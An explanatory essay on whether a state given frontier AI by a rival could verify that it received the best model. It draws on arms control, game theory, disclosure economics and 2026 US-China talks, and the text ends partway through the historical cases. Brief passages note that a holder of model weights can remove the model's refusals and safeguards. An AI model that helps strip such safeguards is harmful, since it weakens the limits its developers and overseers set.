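# Sharing frontier AI between rival states: how a recipient could verify that it gets the best model

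## What an offer to share frontier AI involves and why a rival would doubt it

Sharing frontier AI between rival states would mean that one government lets a military and economic rival use its most capable AI model. "Frontier AI" usually means models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. The recipient would normally give up something in return, such as part of its own AI programme. No two rival states are publicly known to have made such a deal, so the evidence on how one might go comes from strategic theory, arms control, past technology transfers, and research on how to verify claims about AI systems.

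Suppose the United States offered to give China the best model that any American developer has. In return, China would stop training models above an agreed size and let inspectors confirm that it had stopped. China accepts, and the model arrives on a drive. Chinese engineers test it for a month and find that it beats everything their country has built. They now know that the model is good, but not whether it is the best, because the drive could hold the same model even if a better one were running in a data centre in Oregon.

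The state that makes such an offer is the sharer, and the state that must judge it is the recipient. The delivered model is the one the recipient actually gets or gets to use. A withheld model is a stronger one that the sharer has and keeps back, whatever it promised. (The example simplifies one thing. American frontier models belong to private companies, so the US government would have to find out what those companies hold before it could promise anything about it. A sharer can be wrong in good faith.)

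### How developers make, run and hand over a model

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random and are set by training. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months, and save the resulting model as a file.

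Developers then train the model further. They adjust the weights from the first long run using examples of good answers, or have the model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. This turns a raw text predictor into a model that can follow instructions or write software, and also teaches it to refuse some requests. The same first run can yield many different models, including one that is excellent at chemistry and one that its developers have trained to be bad at it. A sharer could therefore truthfully state that the delivered model comes from its largest training run while keeping back a better version.

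Running a finished model takes computing power, or compute. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, stresses that developers need compute to serve users as well as to train models. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But an H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the model takes eight of them, and serving millions of people would take far more. A model also tends to do better on hard problems when it gets more computing time per answer. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A recipient with so little compute could have the same weights as the sharer but serve far fewer users and get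 worse answers to hard problems.

Handing over the weights gives the recipient the most control. It can copy the model, study it, train it further, remove its refusals, and keep using it if relations worsen, because the sharer can't take it back. With hosted access, the model stays on the sharer's computers, and the recipient sends questions and gets answers over a network. The sharer can then record every question, slow the service down, filter the answers, swap in a different model, or cut the connection. Under either arrangement, the sharer can also offer less than its best model, such as one that is a generation behind or a narrow one that does medical research and little else. A recipient that fears being cheated will want the weights, but a sharer that fears what the recipient might do with the model will want to host it.

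### Why anyone would share with a rival

Much of the interest in sharing comes from worry about racing. Two states that each fear coming second have reason to deploy powerful systems before testing them properly. If the state that is behind could count on getting the leader's model, it would have less reason to hurry, and the leader could spend more time on safety.

Sharing might also help prevent a war. Suppose a state expects its rival to build, within a year or two, AI that brings a decisive advantage, such as new weapons or a defence that makes everyone else's nuclear missiles useless. Because it would then be unable to resist, it has a motive to strike now, at data centres or more widely. Political scientists call this a preventive war. *Before parity*, an April 2026 essay on American strategy towards China, makes the milder claim that the further behind China perceives itself to be,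 the greater its incentive for sabotage. Sharing would weaken the motive to attack, provided the state that is behind believes the sharing is real.

A state can also offer to share AI in exchange for restraint. In *Chips for Peace*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, that adopt safety rules at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and that receive a share of AI's benefits as compensation. In a deal with a rival, the sharer might provide models for cyber defence in return for a halt to some kinds of AI development and a promise not to steal weights. How much the sharer must offer depends on what it asks for. Money or medical tools might persuade a government to accept safety tests. But a government that stops its own frontier programme gives up its means of catching up, and it would be foolish to do that for the second-best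 model. This is why the recipient in the opening example cares whether it gets the best model, not just a good one.

*Before parity* made the 2026 proposal that comes closest to a sharing deal. It concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic released a preview in April to selected partners only. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The essay suggested that the United States, in exchange for Chinese restraint, could offer "highly controlled access" to a negotiated set of systemically important Chinese firms so that their code could be tested for holes. Anthropic's engineers would conduct the tests, under a cap on how much text the model could process. The essay also proposed a rule for both countries that would give defenders time to catch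 up when a new model crosses a defined capability threshold. China would owe the same restraint if one of its models pulled ahead.

That is about as narrow as sharing can get, because the Chinese firms would receive a list of flaws without ever having access to the model. From the list alone, they couldn't tell whether the engineers had run the full Mythos or a weaker related model, or had left out a flaw that American intelligence agencies would like to keep for themselves. The essay warns against extending cooperation prematurely and holds that a credible conversation about governing AI will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

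Others want cooperation without one state transferring AI to another. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes common safety checks (MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control, and auditors would test American and Chinese models against them, so that both could compete on their merits. A certificate from such an audit would help a buyer judge whether a model is safe, but not whether the seller has a better one.

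### The case against sharing at all

A month after the Mythos proposal, Anthropic, which makes Mythos, published what amounts to the opposing case. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. One reason it gives is that powerful AI may let authoritarian governments repress people without the human enforcers they have always depended on. Another is that a government that controls a model with a new military capability, such as autonomous targeting, could field it within weeks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had reached the level of Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used the model to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.

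On racing, Anthropic reaches the opposite conclusion from the advocates of sharing. When Chinese developers are close behind, it argues, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before they have tested them enough, and governments become reluctant to regulate. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks they go best when the American lead is large. (Anthropic sells models in competition with Chinese developers, so the policy it recommends would also help its business.)

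The two camps disagree about racing largely because they imagine different rivals. Anthropic has in mind a rival that catches up by its own efforts and keeps competing, while the proposals for sharing assume one that catches up through a deal and agrees in return to stop competing. If the rival keeps to the deal, most of Anthropic's argument about racing no longer applies. If it doesn't, the sharer has strengthened a competitor and still faces a close race. The arguments about repression and military use apply either way, since the recipient would have the model. They are hardest to answer when the sharer hands over weights, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Rewarding a rival's restraint also gives other governments a reason to build up AI programmes so that they have something to trade away.

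Recipients may also not want the model. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor users' activity.

### What the recipient has to find out

If the offer comes anyway, the recipient's doubt splits into three questions:

1. Is the delivered model what the sharer says it is?
2. Does the sharer have a stronger model now?
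3. Will the sharing continue?

Checking the delivered model is the easiest of these tasks because the recipient can test it directly on problems and compare the results with the sharer's description. If the sharer hosts the model, checking is harder because the sharer can change it between testing and use, but the recipient can still query it.

The recipient wants to confirm a negative claim, that the sharer has no stronger model. A sharer could prove that it had one by producing it, but it has no such direct way to prove that it doesn't. If it opens a data centre to inspectors, the model may be in another one, and if it shows its records, it may keep a second set. A model that nobody is running is also easier to hide than a missile, because it needs only a drive rather than a silo or a launcher. Making a model is harder to hide because it takes chips, electricity and staff, so a case for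 the negative claim has to account for the places where a stronger model could have come from. A search that finds nothing is evidence for the claim only if it would probably have found a stronger model had there been one.

A rival could have reason to doubt the offer even if the sharer is honest. In the spring of 2026, anyone who judged Anthropic by its generally available models would have underestimated it, because Mythos was available only to selected partners. Developers test new models before releasing them and keep working after a delivery, so a model that was the sharer's best in March may no longer be its best in June.

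Whether the delivered model is genuine, and whether a better one exists today, are facts that the sharer knows or could find out and the recipient does not. This is an information problem, and evidence can reduce it. Whether sharing will continue is something nobody can know yet, including the sharer. The sharer may sincerely intend to deliver next year's model, then find itself so far ahead that delivering would give up a decisive advantage while refusing would do it almost no harm. A promise has a commitment problem when it fails because its maker will later gain by breaking it and others foresee this. Even proof that the sharer's president was sincere at signing would not solve that problem. Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union raised the same difficulty in the 1980s.

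The form of transfer changes how much the recipient stands to lose. A recipient that holds the weights keeps this year's model even if the sharer later withdraws, though the sharer can still withhold next year's. With hosted access, it can lose everything in a day. MacCarthy, writing weeks after a US order of June 2026 on foreign access to American models, described export-control directives as an "effective kill switch" and expected other countries to hesitate before relying on American AI alone. The sharer also faces a commitment problem, since a recipient that has the weights could restart the programme it had promised to stop. Better inspection does little to solve either problem, because even if inspectors established in January that no withheld model exists, both governments could be just as unsure about December.

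### Where the United States and China stand

The agreements that the two countries reached in 2026 cover talks, warnings and human control over weapons, and none of them is a deal to share models.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have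 to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in the new working groups.

The two governments released different versions of even this short text. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and said, according to Berkowitz, that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which also differ on whether the next exchange would come "by November" (the American version) or "in November" (the Chinese). These differences are small, but a promise to hand over "the best model" would leave the two governments far more room for conflicting interpretations.

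In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. By 10 November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was again describing possible cooperation. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026) and warned against illusions about their differences. The exchange on testing is the agenda item closest to what a recipient would need, because each government could learn how the other measures its models.

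Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It mentions no separate round of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

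Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said in remarks carried by AsiaOne that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. So Washington was restricting the compute that a Chinese recipient would need to run a delivered model. The chip disputes were still unresolved when the leaders parted, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two leaders to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

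## When a state gains by holding back its best model

Before testing anything, the recipient can roughly estimate how tempted the sharer is to cheat. The stronger the temptation, the better the recipient's inspections have to be, and in some cases no inspection is good enough.

### A calculation of the motive to cheat

Suppose the sharer gains g by keeping a stronger model secret. With probability p, the recipient finds out and the sharer loses L, which covers the concessions it was receiving, its standing with other governments and the harm from a renewed race.

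A withheld model that the sharer has only begun to use may lose most of its value on exposure, because the recipient can demand a copy or restart its own programme. The sharer then gets g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cheating pays when (1 − p) × g is greater than p × L. Honesty is the better choice when

p > g / (g + L)

But suppose the sharer has already used the withheld model to find the security holes in the recipient's power grid. Exposure doesn't take that knowledge away. The sharer gets g whatever happens and risks only L, so honesty is the better choice when

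p > g / L

Take L = 30, in made-up units. To deter cheating, the recipient's chance of catching it would have to be above these figures:

| Gain from a secret lead (g) | If exposure ends the gain | If the sharer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 33% |
| 30 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 77% | impossible |
| 300 | 91% | impossible |

If the penalty for being caught holding back the best model is 30 and the lead is worth 10, which might be a modest commercial edge, inspectors who would catch a little over a third of all cheating could deter it. If the lead is worth 300, they would have to catch more than nine cases in ten, even if a state that is caught loses the gain. If it keeps the gain, a penalty of 30 would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. With an even chance of detection, the penalty would then have to be more than 600.

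Detection counts towards p only if it comes before the sharer has turned the withheld model into an advantage it can keep. If inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding the model, they have a 66% chance of finding it within three years. But if the sharer needs only one year to gain that advantage, p is 30%.

### Why a decisive advantage changes the answer

The figure of 300 stands for what some writers call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a state can get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies whether the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. It describes a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger.

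The calculation above leaves out this difficulty because it treats L as fixed. Most of L comes from what other states do to a cheat, such as imposing sanctions or refusing further deals. A state with a decisive advantage has less to fear from these responses, so the success that raises g also lowers L. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which assumes that the victim will still be able to respond.

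They also describe a "type shift problem". Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power. A recipient could correctly judge that today's American government does not want to exploit a lead and still be wrong about the government that eventually has one.

A decisive advantage may not be possible. To gain one over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, and Patell and Guest think this would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. But even a small chance of a decisive advantage can give the sharer a strong reason to hold back its best model. If the sharer sees a 10% chance that a secret lead is worth 300 and a 90% chance that it is worth 10, the lead is worth 39 on average, with most of that coming from the 10% chance. With L still at 30, the recipient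 needs a 57% chance of detection, up from 25%, if exposure ends the gain. If the sharer keeps the gain after exposure, no chance of detection is high enough.

A sharer's incentive to hold back its best model depends on its own estimate of the advantage it would gain. A recipient that thinks decisive advantages are unrealistic still has to worry about a sharer that believes in them, and it can look for evidence of that belief in the sharer's military plans and budgets. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) formally analyzes races for dangerous military technology and finds that they are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

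### Why promises fail when power is shifting

Political scientists worked out much of this logic for war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments would fight when a peaceful split could leave both better off. If two states dispute something worth $100, have equal chances of winning a war, and would each bear $20 in war costs, each expects $30 from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. Fearon found two convincing reasons why they might still fight. States may be unable to commit themselves to the split, and they may have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent.

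The commitment problem arises even if both governments know everything about each other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several versions of it to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The state that is growing stronger wants to make enough concessions to keep its rival from attacking until the shift is complete. It offers a generous share of future benefits, but both sides know that it can take most of them by force once it is strong. It can credibly promise at most everything it has now plus whatever it won't be able to take later.

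Suppose all future benefits are worth 100, without discounting for time, and the growing state will be able to secure 90 of them after the shift. It can credibly promise its rival only the remaining 10 and, say, 5 from what it holds today. If the rival could secure 40 by acting now, an offer of 15 won't stop it. The growing state may sincerely offer 50, but the rival has no reason to count on more than 15.

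In a sharing deal, the sharer is the state that grows stronger. The models it can hand over today are like the 5 in the example, and the models it promises for later years come out of the future benefits. A recipient should therefore give full value to what it receives at signing and very little to deliveries due after a decisive shift in power. Inspectors can't change this, because the recipient already knows what the sharer will want.

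How large does the shift have to be? Powell gives a simple condition for a war in which the winner takes everything. Let d be the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys, and Δ (delta) the increase in the growing state's chance of winning. If governments care enough about the future, its rival prefers to fight now when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to justify preventive war. If war destroys half, no shift is enough, since a shift can't exceed 100 points. A nuclear war would destroy at least that much, which is a reason to expect preventive war between nuclear powers to be rare. But Powell derives a more general condition that covers any action that locks in a state's position but wastes part of what is at stake. A recipient that fears a decisive American lead could sabotage data centres or restart its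 own programme. If such a step wasted only 5% of what was at stake, a shift of about 5 points would justify it, so a sharing deal can collapse well before either state considers war.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell discusses an earlier result of Fearon's on states bargaining over territory that itself confers military strength. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the states keep revising the border and never fight. Bargaining can break down if one concession shifts power sharply, for example because it includes a mountain pass. By analogy, a deal could survive many small improvements in AI, with the terms adjusted each time, but fail over one model that crosses a military threshold.

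More information can even make matters worse. In the 1930s Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made ever larger concessions. By Powell's account, Britain went to war because it had become increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it was still unsure. Good inspections could likewise convince a recipient that the sharer is about to pull far ahead. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to a state that is close to building superintelligence, and treats commitment as the more serious of the two.

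### Why the sharer's word carries so little information

Private information is the part of the problem that a recipient can do something about. Fearon asks why governments don't tell each other what they know, when doing so would spare both a war. He answers that each also wants a good bargain. In his analysis, a state may announce which interests it would fight for, but it gives up nothing by doing so. If its rival demanded less after a tough announcement, every state would make one, whether or not it meant to fight. The rival therefore learns nothing and makes the same demand whatever it hears. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from Russia. Three days later Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change German leaders' minds.

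A state's announcement that it has no stronger model does not by itself show that it is sharing its best one, because honest and dishonest sharers would both say so. Fearon shows that an announcement can carry information if making it brings a loss that a less resolved state would not accept. A sharer could look for assurances that work the same way.

Japan's position before its war with Russia in 1904 was closer to the sharer's. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have compromised, and most historians think that Japan would have as well. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned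 to win. A sharer that truly has no stronger model is in a similar position. The recipient has no reason to take its word, and the evidence that would support it, such as a full list of the sharer's data centres and what runs in them, would also help a saboteur or a thief.

### Lemons and the missing proof

Economists have studied the same difficulty in ordinary markets. The classic paper is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded Akerlof a Nobel prize, it called the paper probably the most important single contribution to its field. A "lemon" is a bad used car, and only the seller knows whether a car is one.

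Suppose a market has equal numbers of cars worth $10,000, $6,000 and $2,000 to buyers, and each owner would sell for 80% of that value. Buyers who can't tell the cars apart offer the average, $6,000. Owners of the best cars want $8,000, so they keep them. The remaining cars are worth $4,000 on average, so buyers lower their offer to that, and owners of the $6,000 cars, who want $4,800, withdraw too. Only the $2,000 cars sell, although buyers would have paid enough for the better cars if they could have identified them.

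A rival that suspects it will receive a second-best model will offer only the concessions that such a model is worth. It might accept safety inspections, for instance, but refuse to halt its frontier programme. A sharer that means to deliver its best model may find these concessions too small and withdraw, while one that plans to keep its best model can accept them because it is giving up less. Readiness to accept small concessions is therefore a mild warning sign. The recipient is also in a worse position than the buyer of a used car, because the sharer chooses which model to deliver after it has seen the offer.

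Sellers can escape the lemons trap by proving that their goods are good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and he may stay silent but not lie. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Since the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, the seller does best to tell the whole truth, even if he has no competitors.

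*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal but not falsify them. In every reasonable equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), he discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

If the sharer could easily and safely let the recipient test the delivered model but refuses, the recipient should assume that the model would do badly. This inference is weaker when proof is difficult or would reveal something else. A state that refuses to open a military data centre may be hiding a better model or other military secrets.

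The argument fails altogether for the claim that no better model exists. Milgrom notes that his result assumes a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which the recipient can't do. Grossman limits his result similarly. A doctor can easily prove where he went to medical school, but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because nobody has said what "best" means.

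*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why company managers are sometimes reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. If investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, they can't treat silence as an admission of bad news, because the manager may simply have no forecast. A state that receives a model from a rival faces a similar problem. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the sharer is holding back a stronger model. If honest sharers could prove that they had none, they would all do so, and silence would expose the others. Because they can't prove it, honest and dishonest sharers offer the same assurance, and the recipient's estimate stays at 20%.

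Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A recipient that lets the sharer choose ten tests for the delivered model should expect the ten on which it does best, and should treat the scores as an upper limit on the model's general ability.

### A deal in which the sharer keeps its lead

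A promise of the best model may be the wrong thing for the recipient to ask for. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a deal in which the sharer hands over older knowledge, openly keeps its lead, and in return faces no competition. Stafford and Trager named the deal after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and checks that they aren't building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, although its public summary gives the same main results.

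The analysis takes the form of a game between a leader and a laggard, here the sharer and the recipient. Each has a stock of AI knowledge that it counts in whole units, and the sharer starts ahead by a gap of G units. Somewhere above them lies a breakthrough, "transformative AI", that would change the strategic situation for good. Neither knows how far away it is. The game continues round after round until somebody gets there, and each round has these steps:

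1. Each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and yields one new unit of knowledge with probability ν (nu). With probability φ (phi) it also causes an accident or other harm that costs both states λ (lambda).
2. Both states see the results. Each discovery that advances the frontier has a probability θ (theta) of being the breakthrough, which ends the race.
3. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share, from none of it to all of it.

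Every unit of knowledge is worth α (alpha) per round. A state gets all of that value if it alone has the unit, and half if both states have it. Suppose α = 0.9, the sharer has five units, and the recipient has three of them. The recipient gets 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 per round. The sharer gets 1.35 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.15. If the sharer shares one more unit, it loses 0.45 per round and the recipient gains the same amount. The winner of the race receives τ (tau) in every later round, and the loser loses κ (kappa). Knowledge that the sharer has already tested carries no risk of accidents for the recipient.

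Under the deal, the recipient does no research. Each time the sharer makes a discovery, it passes on one unit of less advanced knowledge, so the gap stays at G. The sharer does not share the final discovery, which is the breakthrough. If the sharer makes a discovery and passes nothing on, or if the recipient does any research, cooperation ends for good and both states behave as they would have without a deal, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

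In one case that Stafford and Trager worked through, both states keep the deal only when the gap between them is exactly two units. At a gap of one, the recipient is close enough to winning that it would rather race. At three or more, the sharer would probably win anyway and prefers to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The case uses ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. The expected loss from accidents, λ × φ, is 0.25 for each state that does research, and a payoff one round later counts for 95% as much. With other values, the deal can hold at more than one gap.

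With θ = 0.1, the sharer makes ten discoveries on average and shares all but the last, which is the breakthrough. The nine shared discoveries are worth 9 × 0.45 = 4.05 per round to the recipient, almost exactly what it then loses, κ = 4, by losing the race. The recipient also avoids the cost of research and the accidents that its own programme would have caused, so the deal can be worth accepting even though the sharer gets the breakthrough.

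When Stafford and Trager lowered the stakes by cutting κ from 4 to 1, no gap led to a deal. The recipient would have accepted any gap, but the sharer had too little to fear from losing and preferred to keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes therefore help here, whereas in the cheating calculation they made honesty impossible. A sharer that promises its best model has to give up the large prize, so a larger prize increases the temptation to cheat. Stafford and Trager's sharer keeps the prize and shares older knowledge to remove a competitor for it.

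The outcome also depends on α, the everyday value of AI. If α is low, a recipient that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal. If α is very high, neither state holds back, and they race whatever the gap between them. For values in between, if accidents would do enough harm, the sharer keeps sharing even with a huge lead, because it doesn't want the recipient to cause an accident. Otherwise, the deal works only if the gap is in the middle range, discoveries come fast, each discovery has a low chance of being the breakthrough, and the stakes are high.

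The game therefore supports a promise to keep the recipient within a fixed distance of the frontier (a bounded lag), but not a promise to share the best model. A bounded lag is also easier to police. Concealing today's best model might be worth 300 to the sharer, while concealing one it replaced a year ago might be worth 10. If exposure ends the gain, the table above gives the required chance of detection as 91% for today's model and 25% for the older one.

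### When the recipient cannot see the sharer's progress

In the basic game, the recipient sees every discovery and knows when a unit is due. In Stafford and Trager's extension, called Hidden Discoveries, the recipient cannot tell whether the sharer has made progress, so the deal requires the sharer to deliver one unit every K rounds. The deal ends if a unit fails to arrive or the recipient does research.

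The recipient now only has to notice whether a delivery came, rather than establish what the sharer is hiding. But discoveries are random, so the gap now drifts. The discovery rate of 0.4 per round from the earlier example can illustrate the choice of K, though Stafford and Trager do not say that the deal would hold at these values. The breakthrough then comes after 25 rounds on average, by which time the sharer has made about ten discoveries. With one delivery every three rounds, it has handed over eight units, and the gap has grown from two to about four. With one every two rounds, twelve deliveries fall due, enough to close the gap.

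A sharer with no lead has nothing to deliver, and the recipient can't tell whether a missed delivery came from bad luck or cheating. If deliveries are due every two rounds and the sharer starts with a lead of two, there is about a 5% chance that an honest sharer makes no discovery in the first six rounds and misses its third delivery. The recipient still ends the deal, because cheating sharers would also claim bad luck if it accepted that excuse.

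Even so, Stafford and Trager found parameter values at which both states keep to the timetable. Their numerical results suggest that the timetable works when discoveries are neither too likely nor too rare, when their value is in a middle range, and when any one of them is unlikely to be the breakthrough. Because the recipient can't see what the other state has discovered, it has a weaker guarantee. It gets a steady flow of knowledge but can't be sure how far behind it is.

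Stafford and Trager worry little about the sharer's secrets for two further reasons. First, a sharer can probably hide progress only if it doesn't commercialise it, which reduces the gain from hiding it. Second, a recipient that cooperates has already conceded the breakthrough, so it loses little more if the sharer secretly makes progress towards it. The first reason has grown weaker since 2022, because a government can now benefit substantially from a model that only a few selected organisations may use, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos showed. The second will reassure only a recipient that accepts losing the race.

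The sharer may also be unable to check on the recipient. In another extension, Hidden Research, the recipient can do research in secret while it collects its deliveries. It can't make much use of what it finds without being noticed, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, the recipient gains from secret research, and the sharer, expecting this, never agrees to share. For others, particularly when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely or damaging, the recipient does better by not doing secret research, even though nobody can check.

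These results all assume that the two governments agree on what a unit of knowledge is, but nobody has defined such a unit for real AI systems. Stafford and Trager suggest that a treaty could instead require the sharer to hand over all its research up to a certain date, or to disclose specified milestones on a schedule. The first option still relies on the sharer's claim that nothing is missing, but the claim covers only past research, which the sharer has less reason to lie about.

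### Why technology can work where payments fail

A sharer could offer money instead. In some versions of the game, payments work as well as sharing, and in some they work when sharing doesn't. But in other cases a deal to share technology holds and a deal to pay money doesn't.

If the sharer pays the recipient not to race, the gap between them can still grow. Suppose the recipient would give up racing once it was eight units behind. When the gap reaches eight, the sharer can stop paying without starting a race, and it will. The recipient expects this and would rather race at seven, while it still has a chance. The sharer, expecting a race at seven, has no reason to keep paying at six. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, until neither side sees any point in starting the arrangement. The exception is when discoveries are so slow that the last stage of payments lasts long enough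 for the recipient to be content to wait for the end. A single large payment does no better, because the recipient can take the money and keep racing.

When the sharer provides knowledge, the recipient advances with every delivery, so it can still credibly threaten to resume the race, and the sharer has a continuing reason to deliver. *The IAEA Solution* presents this as the main advantage of sharing technology over paying a rival to stay out. Sharing addresses part of the commitment problem that Powell described, because it prevents the slow shift in power that would otherwise make the sharer's promise worthless, but it does not prevent the sudden shift when the breakthrough arrives.

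Hosted access counts as compensation rather than knowledge sharing. Stafford and Trager mention in a note that the leader could compensate the laggard by letting it use a technology without learning how it works, for example over a network. A recipient that spends five years sending questions to American computers may become much richer, but it learns little about building such a system, and its threat to re-enter the race weakens. Receiving the weights would teach it more, but they don't contain the methods and experience that went into making them, which is the knowledge that "sharing" refers to in the game.

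The game also makes resuming the race too easy. A recipient that has done no research for twenty rounds can start again the next day, with the same chance of a discovery as the sharer. In reality its best researchers would have left for other work, and it might not have the chips. China's shortage of computing power already makes its threat to resume the race weaker than one would expect from the gap between Chinese and American models. If the recipient proves its good faith by closing its training centres, it removes part of the sharer's reason to keep delivering. Stafford and Trager see some value in letting the recipient cheat on a small scale, because it might then join a deal it would otherwise refuse, and the sharer could tolerate the risk as long as it would notice any larger cheating.

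## What happened when states shared or sold technology to others

A recipient can also look at how states have behaved in seven cases since 1943, which cover missile defence, atomic bombs, conventional weapons, cipher machines, satellite navigation and AI. No state in these cases promised a rival its best technology and then handed it over, and in several the two sides were allies, or buyer and seller. A recipient can still learn from each case what the sharer promised and delivered, what the other side could check, how the truth came out, and what happened next.

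### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space, in 1983. Soviet leaders feared that a United States with such a shield could strike first and then stop the few missiles the Soviet Union had left to fire back. Reagan offered to share the shield when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018).

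The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on a June 1986 meeting quotes the plan Reagan outlined to his advisers. Under it, both countries would continue their research, and whichever was ready to test would invite the other to watch. Neither would deploy anything until they had agreed to cut their ballistic missiles. A country whose tests showed that its system worked would share it. The Soviets could have checked part of this by watching the tests.

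Reagan's staff struggled to turn the idea into a plan. A month later, John Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* reported on a proposal for joint American and Soviet control of defences in space. Officials from several agencies had concluded that joint control might let the Soviets secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. They had also drawn up criteria for other proposals, which had to show credibly that the United States sought no advantage but also be consistent with American policy on technology transfer.

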